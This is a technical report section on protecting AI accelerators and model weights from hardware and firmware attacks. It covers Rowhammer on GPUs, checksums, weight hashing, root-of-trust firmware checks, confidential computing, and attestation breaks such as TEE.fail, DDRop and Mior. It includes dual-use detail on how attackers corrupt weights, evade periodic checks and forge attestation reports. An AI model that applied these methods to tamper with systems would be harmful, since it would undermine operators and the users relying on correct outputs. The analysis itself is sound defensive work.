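RFM also gives attackers a new way to deny service. A tenant who keeps opening rows can push a bank to its upper limit and block everyone else with data there. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used this method to slow other programs by a factor of 4.8 on average. They also used the pauses as a side channel to work out which program another user was running. A slowdown is much less serious than a takeover and ends when the attacker stops, but a provider that rents out shared GPUs would need to watch for it.

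### Per-Row Activation Counting

Per-Row Activation Counting (PRAC) gives every memory row a counter that records how many times the row is opened. *PVAC* (2026) explains that no bits flip if the memory refreshes a row's neighbours before the count reaches the level at which flips can occur. When a count gets too high, the memory controller holds back requests to allow time for those refreshes.

On the most vulnerable card in the GPUThor tests, flipping a bit took about 12,300 row openings. An early refresh could be triggered whenever a row's count reaches 5,000, which leaves a margin even if an attacker hammers the rows on both sides of the target. GPUThor's 110,000 openings per refresh period would then trigger 22 early refreshes. Decoys would no longer help the attacker, because opening other rows does not affect the hammered row's count. A counter that reaches 5,000 needs 13 bits, less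 than 0.2% of a one-kilobyte row, although the circuits that update it take up more space.

The main cost is time, because the chip has to update the counter whenever it closes a row. *PRACtical* (2025) reports that closing a row takes 36 nanoseconds instead of 15, and that the shortest interval between two openings in the same bank rises from 47 to 52 nanoseconds. Estimates of the overall slowdown vary widely:

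| Study | Method | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| *PRACtical* | DDR5 timings applied to ordinary programs | 6%, and up to 20% for some programs |
| *Loaded Dice* (2026) | Comparison across DDR5 speeds | 2.2% on slow memory, 14% on fast memory |
| *Per-Row Activation Counting on Real Hardware* (2025) | PRAC timings applied to real Intel processors | 1.06% |

The test on real processors is the best evidence of the overhead on ordinary computers, but it provides little evidence about GPUs. GPU memory is faster, which would increase the overhead if the trend in *Loaded Dice* continues, but GPUs are also good at doing other work while they wait for memory, which would reduce it. *GPUThor* describes the overhead on GPUs as unexplored.

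### What current GPU memory has

| Protection | Status |
|---|---|
| ECC that repairs one flip | Available on workstation and data-centre GPUs, and often off by default with GDDR6 |
| Codes that repair several flips anywhere in a block | Proposed for GPUs |
| On-die correction | Present in HBM2e, HBM3 and GDDR7 |
| Refresh Management | In the GDDR6 and HBM3 standards, and detected on some GeForce cards |
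| Directed Refresh Management | In the HBM4 standard |
| Per-Row Activation Counting | Optional in DDR5, and only proposed for GPU memory |

A feature in a memory standard protects data only when both the memory and its controller use it. TechSpot reports that CPUs with DDR5 had not yet adopted one such feature, Refresh Management. Nazaraliyev and colleagues detected Refresh Management from timing on two generations of GeForce cards, and the feature may explain why GPUThor failed on some cards with GDDR6X.

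Some NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs can also replace a whole memory channel, a section of memory with its own connection to the GPU. NVIDIA's *RAS Repair* explains that after the GPU has replaced two rows in the same bank, the next uncorrectable error there triggers a swap to a spare channel, if one is available. The swap takes effect at the next reboot. Without a spare channel, the GPU keeps replacing rows until no spare rows remain, according to NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*.

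Channel repair keeps a GPU with failing memory in service longer, but it does not prevent Rowhammer, which works on healthy cells. An attacker who managed to flip bits on such a GPU could use up a spare channel with three uncorrectable errors in one bank. Lin and colleagues expect the feature to slow, but not stop, attacks that rely on these errors. Repairs can also cause false alarms. NVIDIA says a similar repair on the older Hopper generation made some GPUs fail attestation, a check of their hardware and software, until owners updated the driver.

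### Checking a multiplication by its sums

Checksums can show whether a chip multiplied correctly, because the row and column sums of a product follow from the numbers that went into it. In this example, a semicolon starts a new row:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], A × B = [19 22; 43 50]

The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these sums by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, which must equal the column sums of the product. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, which must equal the row sums of the product.

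Suppose a faulty circuit changes the 22 to 30.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual row sum | Predicted row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 30 | 49 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 | 93 |
| Actual column sum | 62 | 80 | | |
| Predicted column sum | 62 | 72 | | |

Row 1 and column 2 are both too high by 8, so the error lies where they cross, and subtracting 8 restores the 22. Two errors can be ambiguous. If 19 and 50 were both too high by 8, every row and column would disagree by 8, as they would if the errors were in 22 and 43. *Grid-like Error-Correcting Codes for Matrix Multiplication with Better Correcting Capability* (2025) describes codes that can correct more errors, but they make a multiplication take 24% to 37% longer, according to a comparison in *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026).

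Napolean and colleagues locate several errors by also computing weighted sums, in which each number is multiplied by its position. In the example, the ordinary sum for row 1 is wrong by 8 and the weighted sum is wrong by 2 × 8 = 16. Dividing 16 by 8 gives 2, the column with the error. The method randomly assigns rows and columns to groups so that most errors end up in separate groups, then recalculates each suspect number before correcting it.

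Checksums need little arithmetic. Multiplying two grids of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications, and the row and column checks need only about 0.1% as many. But the chip also has to spend time reading the large grids again. On an H100, Napolean and colleagues' routine check took 0.78 to 3.06 milliseconds, while the multiplications took 0.35 to 12.47 milliseconds. For the shortest multiplication, the check took more than twice as long as the multiplication itself. An earlier design with the check built into the multiplication program was about 9% slower than NVIDIA's standard software, but operators have to replace that software to use it.

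### Rounding and the errors it hides

The example uses whole numbers, so the sums match exactly, but AI chips usually round. In BF16, a chip stores 19.3 as 19.25 and 22.4 as 22.375. These add up to 41.625, while the exact sum is 41.7. The check has to allow for this difference of 0.075, or it would raise an alarm on a healthy chip. As a result, it misses any real error smaller than the tolerance.

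The usual formula for the tolerance does not work for long sums in BF16. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) set the tolerance experimentally, using about 80 million checksum differences from 20,000 correct multiplications on an NVIDIA T4. Khosla aimed for at most one false alarm per million multiplications. With that tolerance, the check caught 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits (76%), below the 90% target Khosla had set in advance. It caught none of 600 changes to the lowest fraction bits.

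Real faults may be harder to catch. Khosla flipped bits in products that had already been computed, but a fault can also occur while the chip is adding up a result. When Napolean and colleagues simulated such faults, many changed the result by only 2% to 9% of a typical value. Khosla notes that checksums missed the errors on 14 of the 15 faulty production servers that Ma and colleagues tested. That test used 32-bit numbers, which need a much smaller tolerance than BF16.

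*V-ABFT* (2026) reports that checking results before the chip rounds them to 16 bits can reveal errors about 1,000 times smaller than checking them afterwards. Napolean and colleagues get the same benefit from NVIDIA's ordinary software by requesting 32-bit results and rounding them later. They estimate that the extra data makes large multiplications take 3% to 11% longer and a small one 58% longer.

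Checksums work best against large errors. Napolean and colleagues checked one type of multiplication in each layer of a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, and removed over 99% of the damage that 2,048 bit flips did to the model's predictions. ByteDance already uses some checks on matrix arithmetic in AEGIS, but Napolean and colleagues say that operators of production systems generally remove the whole server when it malfunctions and return to an earlier checkpoint, without learning which multiplication went wrong.

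### Why an altered weight passes the check

Suppose an attacker changes the 5 in B to 9 before the multiplication. The product becomes [23 22; 55 50], with column sums 78 and 72. The predicted sums are also computed from the altered B, so they match (for the first column, 4 × 9 + 6 × 7 = 78) and the check does not detect the change. Napolean and colleagues' method does not cover such cases either.

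An operator could save the row sums of B, 11 and 15, when loading a clean model. The predicted row sums of the product would then still be 41 and 93, while the altered product would have row sums of 45 and 105. This mismatch would reveal the change unless the attacker also altered the saved sums. Small changes would still pass because of the rounding tolerance.

### Hashing the weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing even one bit of the file changes the fingerprint. Because hashes are compared exactly, they can detect tiny changes to stored weights, including damage that ECC has miscorrected. A hash can't restore the weights, but the operator can reload them.

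Hashing a 100-gigabyte model on a CPU can take several minutes, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025). The two Intel researchers wrote software that hashes models on a GPU. It splits the model into pieces, hashes many of them at once and combines the hashes in a structure called a Merkle tree. After someone updates part of the model, the software needs to hash only the pieces that changed.

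Spoczynski and Melara say this reduces the time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds. Elsewhere they give a figure of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, or under a tenth of a second for the whole model. The slower figure is more realistic for a model that still has to reach the GPU, since moving 100 gigabytes over PCIe at 32 gigabytes per second takes about three seconds. The faster one could apply only to weights already in the GPU's memory, and would require hashing more than a terabyte per second. *Sentry* (2025), a similar system, reports speed-ups of up to 269 times for models and 180 times for data sets, but only in the most time-critical phases.

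A single check at loading cannot detect later changes, and Eclypsium exploited this gap by changing a model after verification. Hashing the model on the chip that runs it could narrow the gap. However, the sample code in Spoczynski and Melara's paper hashes a file and then reads it again to load the model, so an intruder could replace the file between the two steps.

Repeating the check limits how long an alteration can last. In one of the paper's examples, the check runs every 30 seconds. It would use 10% of the GPU's time if each run occupied the GPU for three seconds, or about 0.3% if each run took a tenth of a second. An intruder who altered the weights just after a check would have almost 30 seconds before the next one, enough to affect about 1,500 answers on a server that handles 50 requests a second. An intruder who could write to memory at will could also restore the correct weights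 before each check, so unpredictable timing is safer. One who controls the host might fake the check's result. The software is a prototype for Intel GPUs, and its developers leave NVIDIA and AMD chips to future work.

### Running the work twice

Running a calculation on two chips and comparing the results can reveal errors too small for a checksum to detect, if both chips perform the steps in the same order. This doubles the computation. A third run, which would triple it, would show which result is probably right. Each run needs a separate chip because a chip with a permanent fault can produce the same wrong number twice.

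Repeating only a sample of the work takes much less computing than repeating all of it. Suppose an attacker has altered one server so that one answer in 1,000 is wrong, and the operator repeats 1% of requests on another server. On average, the operator would find a mismatch after 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 requests, or about 33 minutes at 50 requests a second. That is fast enough to limit a long campaign of silent corruption, but a hidden trigger that affects one request in a million would go undetected for more than three weeks on average.

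Detecting altered weights takes less work by comparing copies of the model than by comparing their answers. Spoczynski and Melara suggest hashing all the copies of a model that run on different GPUs. The hashes should be identical, so a hash that differs points to the affected server. This would not help if an intruder changed the model before the operator distributed it.

### Verified checkpoints

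Spoczynski and Melara's software can also hash each checkpoint and sign the hash with a private key, which exposes any later change. The operator should keep the key away from the training servers, or an intruder there could sign altered checkpoints.

A valid signature does not prove that the weights were correct when the operator saved them. Before signing, the operator could repeat some recent training steps on other chips and compare the results. Repeating ten out of every 1,000 steps would add about 1% to the cost of training. This check would quickly expose a chip that makes errors in most steps, but each set of ten repeated steps would have only a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that affects one step in 10,000.

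### Alarms on corrected errors

ECC repairs single flips without interrupting the program, but the GPU counts them. With ECC off, GPUThor caused an average of 14,300 flips per bank in a day of hammering on the A6000, or about 600 an hour. If ECC repaired and counted most of these, an alarm set at 100 errors would go off after about ten minutes. The attack that gets past ECC needs about four days to find suitable bits, so the operator would have days to remove the attacker.

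Lin and colleagues warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops increasing, so operators need to react early. An attacker might also hammer less intensively to stay below the limit. Ordinary users can read the counter too, so an attacker can use it to find which cells have flipped. Hiding the counter from tenants would make this search harder.

GPUHammer proposes another way to prolong the search, which is to have the driver place data at different physical addresses each time a program runs. Attackers would then have to look for weak cells again, though programs might run more slowly. This would help most with ECC on, since GPUThor needs only about a minute without it.

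### One chip per tenant

A tenant who has a GPU to themselves can't flip bits in another customer's data on it. NVIDIA's confidential computing already assigns whole GPUs to a single virtual machine. Its Multi-Instance GPU feature lets tenants share a GPU but divides the memory by channel, so they never share a bank. According to GPUHammer, both arrangements should stop its attack on another tenant's model, but the paper reports no tests against either.

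The objection to giving each customer a separate chip is that it wastes capacity. Suppose four customers each need a GPU for a fifth of the time. If they share one that costs $2 an hour, each pays 50 cents an hour instead of $2 for a chip that is idle 80% of the time. The extra cost matters most to students, small companies and anyone running a small model. It hardly affects operators of the largest models, who need many whole GPUs anyway.

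A provider could reduce the cost of isolating customers by letting only users from the same company share a chip. Even a customer who rents a whole card could use up its spare memory rows before returning it, so the provider should check for newly replaced rows before renting the card to someone else.

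## Protections for firmware and the running system

Error correction and checksums offer little protection if an intruder controls the firmware beneath them, so many servers check their firmware at every startup, before the operating system loads. Some can also restore damaged firmware from a protected copy or hide a customer's model from the machine's operators.

### From power-on to a signed report

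Firmware checks start in a root of trust, a small protected component that verifies the code before letting it run. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* is an open specification for a root of trust that manufacturers can build into CPUs, GPUs and other data-centre chips.

Caliptra is among the first parts of the chip to start. Its first program is in read-only memory, so neither updates nor attackers can change it. This program loads Caliptra's main firmware and compares the public keys supplied with it against a hash stored in fuses, tiny switches that the manufacturer can set only once. It then checks that nobody has revoked the keys, that the signatures are valid and that the firmware matches the signed hash. If any check fails, the firmware does not run.

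Both the manufacturer and the chip's owner, such as a cloud company, sign the firmware. If the owner has stored a hash of its own key in the chip's fuses, a thief with only the manufacturer's key cannot make firmware that the chip will run. The manufacturer can also revoke a stolen key and switch to another, so it can recover from a theft much more easily than if it had a single permanent key.

An attacker with physical access might lower the voltage at the moment of the signature check so that a bad signature passes. The specification therefore calls for the chip to repeat decisions at critical points and monitor for abnormal conditions. It does not cover attacks that open the chip's package.

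The chip's other firmware starts in stages. Each stage calculates a hash of the next stage's code, known as a measurement, and stores it in Caliptra before running that code. Caliptra adds measurements to registers that firmware cannot simply overwrite:

new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

Leaving out or reordering a measurement changes the final value. Suppose a chip starts with firmware A, switches to a flawed version B without restarting, and then switches to C. The final value for A, B, C differs from the value for A, C, so a customer can tell that B ran even though C has replaced it. This matters because an attacker could have used the flaw in B to leave other changes behind.

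In attestation, the customer sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it and returns the signature with measurements of its firmware and settings and a log of what it ran. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurements with known-good values. The random number prevents an intruder from reusing an old report. Attestation would still miss a hardware Trojan, because the measurements don't cover the chip's circuits.

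### Releasing the key to a model

A model's owner can keep the weights encrypted and give the key only to servers that pass attestation. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the process. A program inside the customer's virtual machine requests the decryption key from a key service and submits signed reports from the CPU and GPU. A verification service compares the reports with known-good values, sometimes using NVIDIA's or Intel's own checking service. If they match, the key service releases the key and the program decrypts the model inside protected memory.

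Altered firmware therefore keeps the model from starting instead of causing wrong answers. Like ECC, this gives up some availability to protect integrity, because an intruder can block startup by changing a single bit of measured firmware. The key service is also a new target. If an attacker took it offline, servers that already had the key could probably keep running, but none could restart with the model until the service returned.

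### Blocking old firmware with known flaws

Firmware keeps its valid signature even after someone finds a flaw in it, so an intruder who can install updates might reinstall an old version and exploit the flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed.

Caliptra prevents this with a security version number in the firmware and a counter in the fuses. For example, a manufacturer that fixes a serious flaw might raise the number from 4 to 5. Once the chip's counter is at 5, the chip rejects all firmware numbered 4 or lower, even with a valid signature. Nobody can lower the counter, because the fuses can't be reset. Under the specification, the counter must be able to reach at least 64, and manufacturers are expected to raise it sparingly.

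The drawback is that an owner cannot go back to the old version if the new one turns out to be faulty. A chip with Caliptra does not necessarily use Caliptra's counter, because manufacturers can switch it off and block old firmware in some other way. Customers can check the measurements, which record whether the counter is off.

### Recovery from a protected copy

NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) announced the final version of SP 800-193, a voluntary guide to protecting firmware, detecting changes to it and restoring it. NIST's 2017 draft covers GPUs and BMCs as well as CPUs.

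Recovery matters most against ransomware because victims who can restore a device themselves don't need to pay to get it back. The draft requires that a successful attack on the running firmware not be enough by itself to make the device unrecoverable. The device must be able to obtain an authentic copy of the firmware, either from its own storage or over a network, and must check the signature before installing it. NIST recommends protecting the stored copy and the recovery program separately from the running firmware. Otherwise, malware such as iLOBleed, which faked its own removal, could interfere with the repair.

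In the earlier example of 1,250 locked servers, repairs by hand cost about $625,000 in idle time. If every server automatically restored itself at the same time in ten minutes, the idle time would cost about $3,300, and there would be almost no reason to pay the ransom.

That assumes the attackers cannot lock the servers again. NIST warns that attack and recovery can repeat if the restored firmware still contains the flaw that let them in. Recovery can also destroy evidence, so the draft advises keeping a copy of the attacked firmware where practical. Some administrators may prefer to start recovery by hand so they can investigate first. SP 800-193 covers only firmware and its settings, so a company whose model files are locked still needs its own backups.

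Not every product that follows the guide can recover from firmware corruption. AMI, the BMC firmware company, explains that a "protected" platform may be unable to restore its firmware fully, while a "recoverable" one can detect and repair corruption. A "resilient" platform meets all the guidelines. Recoverable or resilient platforms are therefore the better choice for buyers worried about ransomware. The draft required devices that detect corruption to be able to start recovery themselves, but the final version, as CHIPS Alliance quotes it, only recommends this, using the word "should".

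Caliptra's core detects bad firmware and signals that the chip needs recovery, but leaves the repair to other components. Version 2.1, which Bryankel (2025) announced on a Microsoft blog, includes a larger subsystem that supports recovery. In this arrangement another component, typically a BMC or similar, sends the chip its firmware at start-up, and Caliptra checks it before the chip runs it. An intruder who controlled the BMC could not make the chip run altered firmware, but could keep it from starting by sending nothing. The operator would then have to recover the BMC before the chip could start.

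### Which products have these protections

NVIDIA's H100 measures its start-up code and firmware and can attest to them, according to *PAL*M* (2026), a study of attestation for generative AI models. NVIDIA offers confidential computing on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that the company will extend it to the Vera Rubin NVL72, a newer server rack. It is less clear which accelerators can restore their own firmware from a protected copy.

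AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the Caliptra project, according to CHIPS Alliance's conference presentation *Caliptra* (2025). CHIPS Alliance also lists ASPEED, Nuvoton and Axiado, which make chips for BMCs, as participants. Their participation makes future products more likely to use the design, but does not show that current ones do.

Server makers can also add a separate root-of-trust chip to the main board. Lattice Semiconductor's *Universal Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR)* describes a chip designed to follow SP 800-193 and a demonstration of it with several Caliptra devices. A separate chip is a sensible way to protect a BMC that lacks a strong root of trust, but someone with physical access can tamper with it more easily than with a root of trust inside the processor.

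### What confidential computing protects on a GPU

Confidential computing is meant to stop the provider's administrators from reading a customer's data while the system is running, which a signature check at start-up does not do. It runs the customer's work in a confidential virtual machine, which the hardware isolates from the provider's operating system and hypervisor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this protection extends to the GPU.

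| Where the data is | How the system protects it |
|---|---|
| Main memory | Encryption, and hardware rules that stop the host's software from reading or changing it |
| PCIe link | Encryption |
| GPU memory | Hardware isolation from the host |
| Links between GPUs | Encryption on Blackwell; on Hopper, one customer gets the whole group of GPUs |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that an accelerator with built-in support, such as the H100, decrypts data as needed and keeps it unencrypted in its private memory. The design therefore relies on preventing others from accessing that memory. A bit flip there would still change a weight, as it would on any other GPU.

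Encryption alone does not detect tampering. With the usual memory encryption, changing one stored bit makes the surrounding 16 bytes decrypt to random-looking data. In FP16, those bytes hold eight weights, each with an even chance of having its top exponent bit set. The chance that at least one weight has that bit set is 255 in 256, so an attacker might ruin the model even without being able to choose the resulting values.

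Multi-GPU systems have another gap. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a customer on NVIDIA's B300 can verify the CPU's report and the GPUs' confidential mode, but not the program that manages the links between GPUs or the routing tables in their switches. The provider controls both. Encryption should keep the provider from reading the traffic, but the provider could still stop the switches from delivering it.

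### NVIDIA's promises and its exclusions

NVIDIA claims "strong guarantees for confidentiality and integrity during execution". Integrity here means that attestation has found the expected software in a trusted environment before any keys are released. It does not guarantee that every answer will be correct, because a marginal circuit in a genuine GPU could still produce silent errors and the customer's own program could still have flaws.

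NVIDIA's threat model excludes side channels, physical attacks and dishonest administrators of the attestation or key service. It does not mention attacks in which software changes a GPU's voltage and clock speed, as in *Lightning*, so it is unclear whether NVIDIA's promise of integrity covers them.

NVIDIA also trusts the provider for availability and states that "confidential computing isn't a defense against denial of service". Even when confidential computing hides data from the host, the host can still switch the machine off, block its network or refuse to start the virtual machine.

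It should still limit extortion by preventing an intruder on the host from copying readable weights and threatening to publish them. But the same intruder could encrypt the model's encrypted files again, which would lock the owner out just as effectively.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers showed how much the exclusion of physical attacks matters. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that fits between a server and its DDR5 memory and records the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but this device cost less than $1,000, and a hobbyist could build it with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system.

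The processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so an attacker who has learned the encrypted forms of certain values can recognise them later without breaking the encryption. The researchers worked out the secret attestation key of a fully updated Intel server by watching it sign a single report.

With that key, they could sign reports claiming that an unprotected computer was a genuine confidential one. They also passed off an NVIDIA GPU report from another computer as their own, and ran GPU work with no protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. The GPU's report was genuine and they had not broken into the GPU, but once they had forged the CPU's report, there was no reliable evidence that both reports came from the same machine. A dishonest provider could use this to give customers answers from an altered model, and the customers' checks would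 still pass.

The researchers also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, despite a newer feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the work does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats them as out of scope and states that AMD plans no mitigations. Both replies are consistent with what the companies had promised. But many customers buy confidential computing because they do not want to trust the provider, whose staff can open the server. For now, confidential computing protects better against a remote intruder than against a dishonest provider.

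According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption in current CPUs. Some services have responded by checking that a server is in a secure data centre, or by accepting only particular CPUs known to be in one.

### Attacks and fixes in 2026

Three further results from 2026 weaken attestation in different ways.

| Attack | Access needed | Result |
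|---|---|---|
| DDRop | Control of the server and a device on its DDR5 memory | The server reads old data as new; forged reports on Intel systems |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor | Reads and changes protected memory on AMD systems; forged reports |
| Diverted connections | Control of a compromised machine and a way to redirect the customer's connection | The customer checks a genuine server but sends data to another |

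*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that interferes with memory, which TEE.fail only observed. The researchers built a small board that makes the memory discard chosen writes, so that old data stays in place. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot tell that it is out of date. The board takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed. It works on a server's main memory, but an attacker could not fit one in the same way to the HBM inside a GPU's package.

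Mior is more worrying for large clouds because it needs no physical access. According to *Mior* (2026), a malicious hypervisor can stop AMD's security processor from setting up important memory protections, yet the processor's start-up checks still pass. Exclusions for physical attacks do not cover Mior, and AMD designed this system to resist a malicious hypervisor. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports a second attack, Skyfall, which also exposes data in AMD's confidential virtual machines. Where new firmware can fix such flaws, blocking old versions is essential because a malicious host has good reason to reinstall them.

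The third attack works because a report identifies software more reliably than it identifies the machine at the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes how a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection and found that none prevented the attack. The flaw affects real systems, including one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages. An internet standards group is now adding formal verification, a mathematical check of the protocol, to its work on the problem.

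### An hour after start-up

Even a genuine report from the right machine mainly describes what the machine loaded. Suppose a server starts at 9:00 and passes attestation, and an intruder changes a weight in GPU memory at 9:30. If the customer asks for another report at 10:00, the chip signs a new random number together with the earlier measurements, without measuring the weights again.

Caliptra records later firmware updates and restarts, but not bit flips. GPUThor changed memory on a running RTX A6000 with ECC on, and Eclypsium altered a model after its files had passed verification. Neither change would have affected start-up measurements. An attacker could also exploit a flaw in a running program without changing any measured file. SP 800-193 requires checks before firmware runs and makes later checks optional.

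Continuous checking would have to cover several kinds of data, including the model's weights. These should stay constant while the model answers questions, so the server can hash them repeatedly and include the result in a signed report. The root of trust is too small to calculate the hash itself. Caliptra, for example, should occupy less than one square millimetre of a large chip and was not designed to process data at high speed. The GPU would have to calculate the hash instead, and the customer would need evidence that the hashing program was intact and had read the weights actually in use.

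Programs are harder to check because an attacker can make unaltered code run in the wrong order. *WarpGuard* (2026) proposes control-flow attestation, which checks the path a program takes as it runs, for programs that run across a CPU and a GPU. Intermediate results are harder still to check. They change with every question and have no known-good hash, so checking them requires checksums or repeated calculations.

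Sending and verifying the reports would be comparatively easy. If 10,000 GPUs each sent one a minute, the operator would have to verify about 167 signatures a second, a modest load for ordinary servers. The operator would also have to decide what happens when a check fails. Stopping the GPU at once protects users from wrong answers, but it lets anyone who can flip a single bit cause an outage. If another GPU is free, moving the work to it with a clean copy of the model avoids most of that outage.
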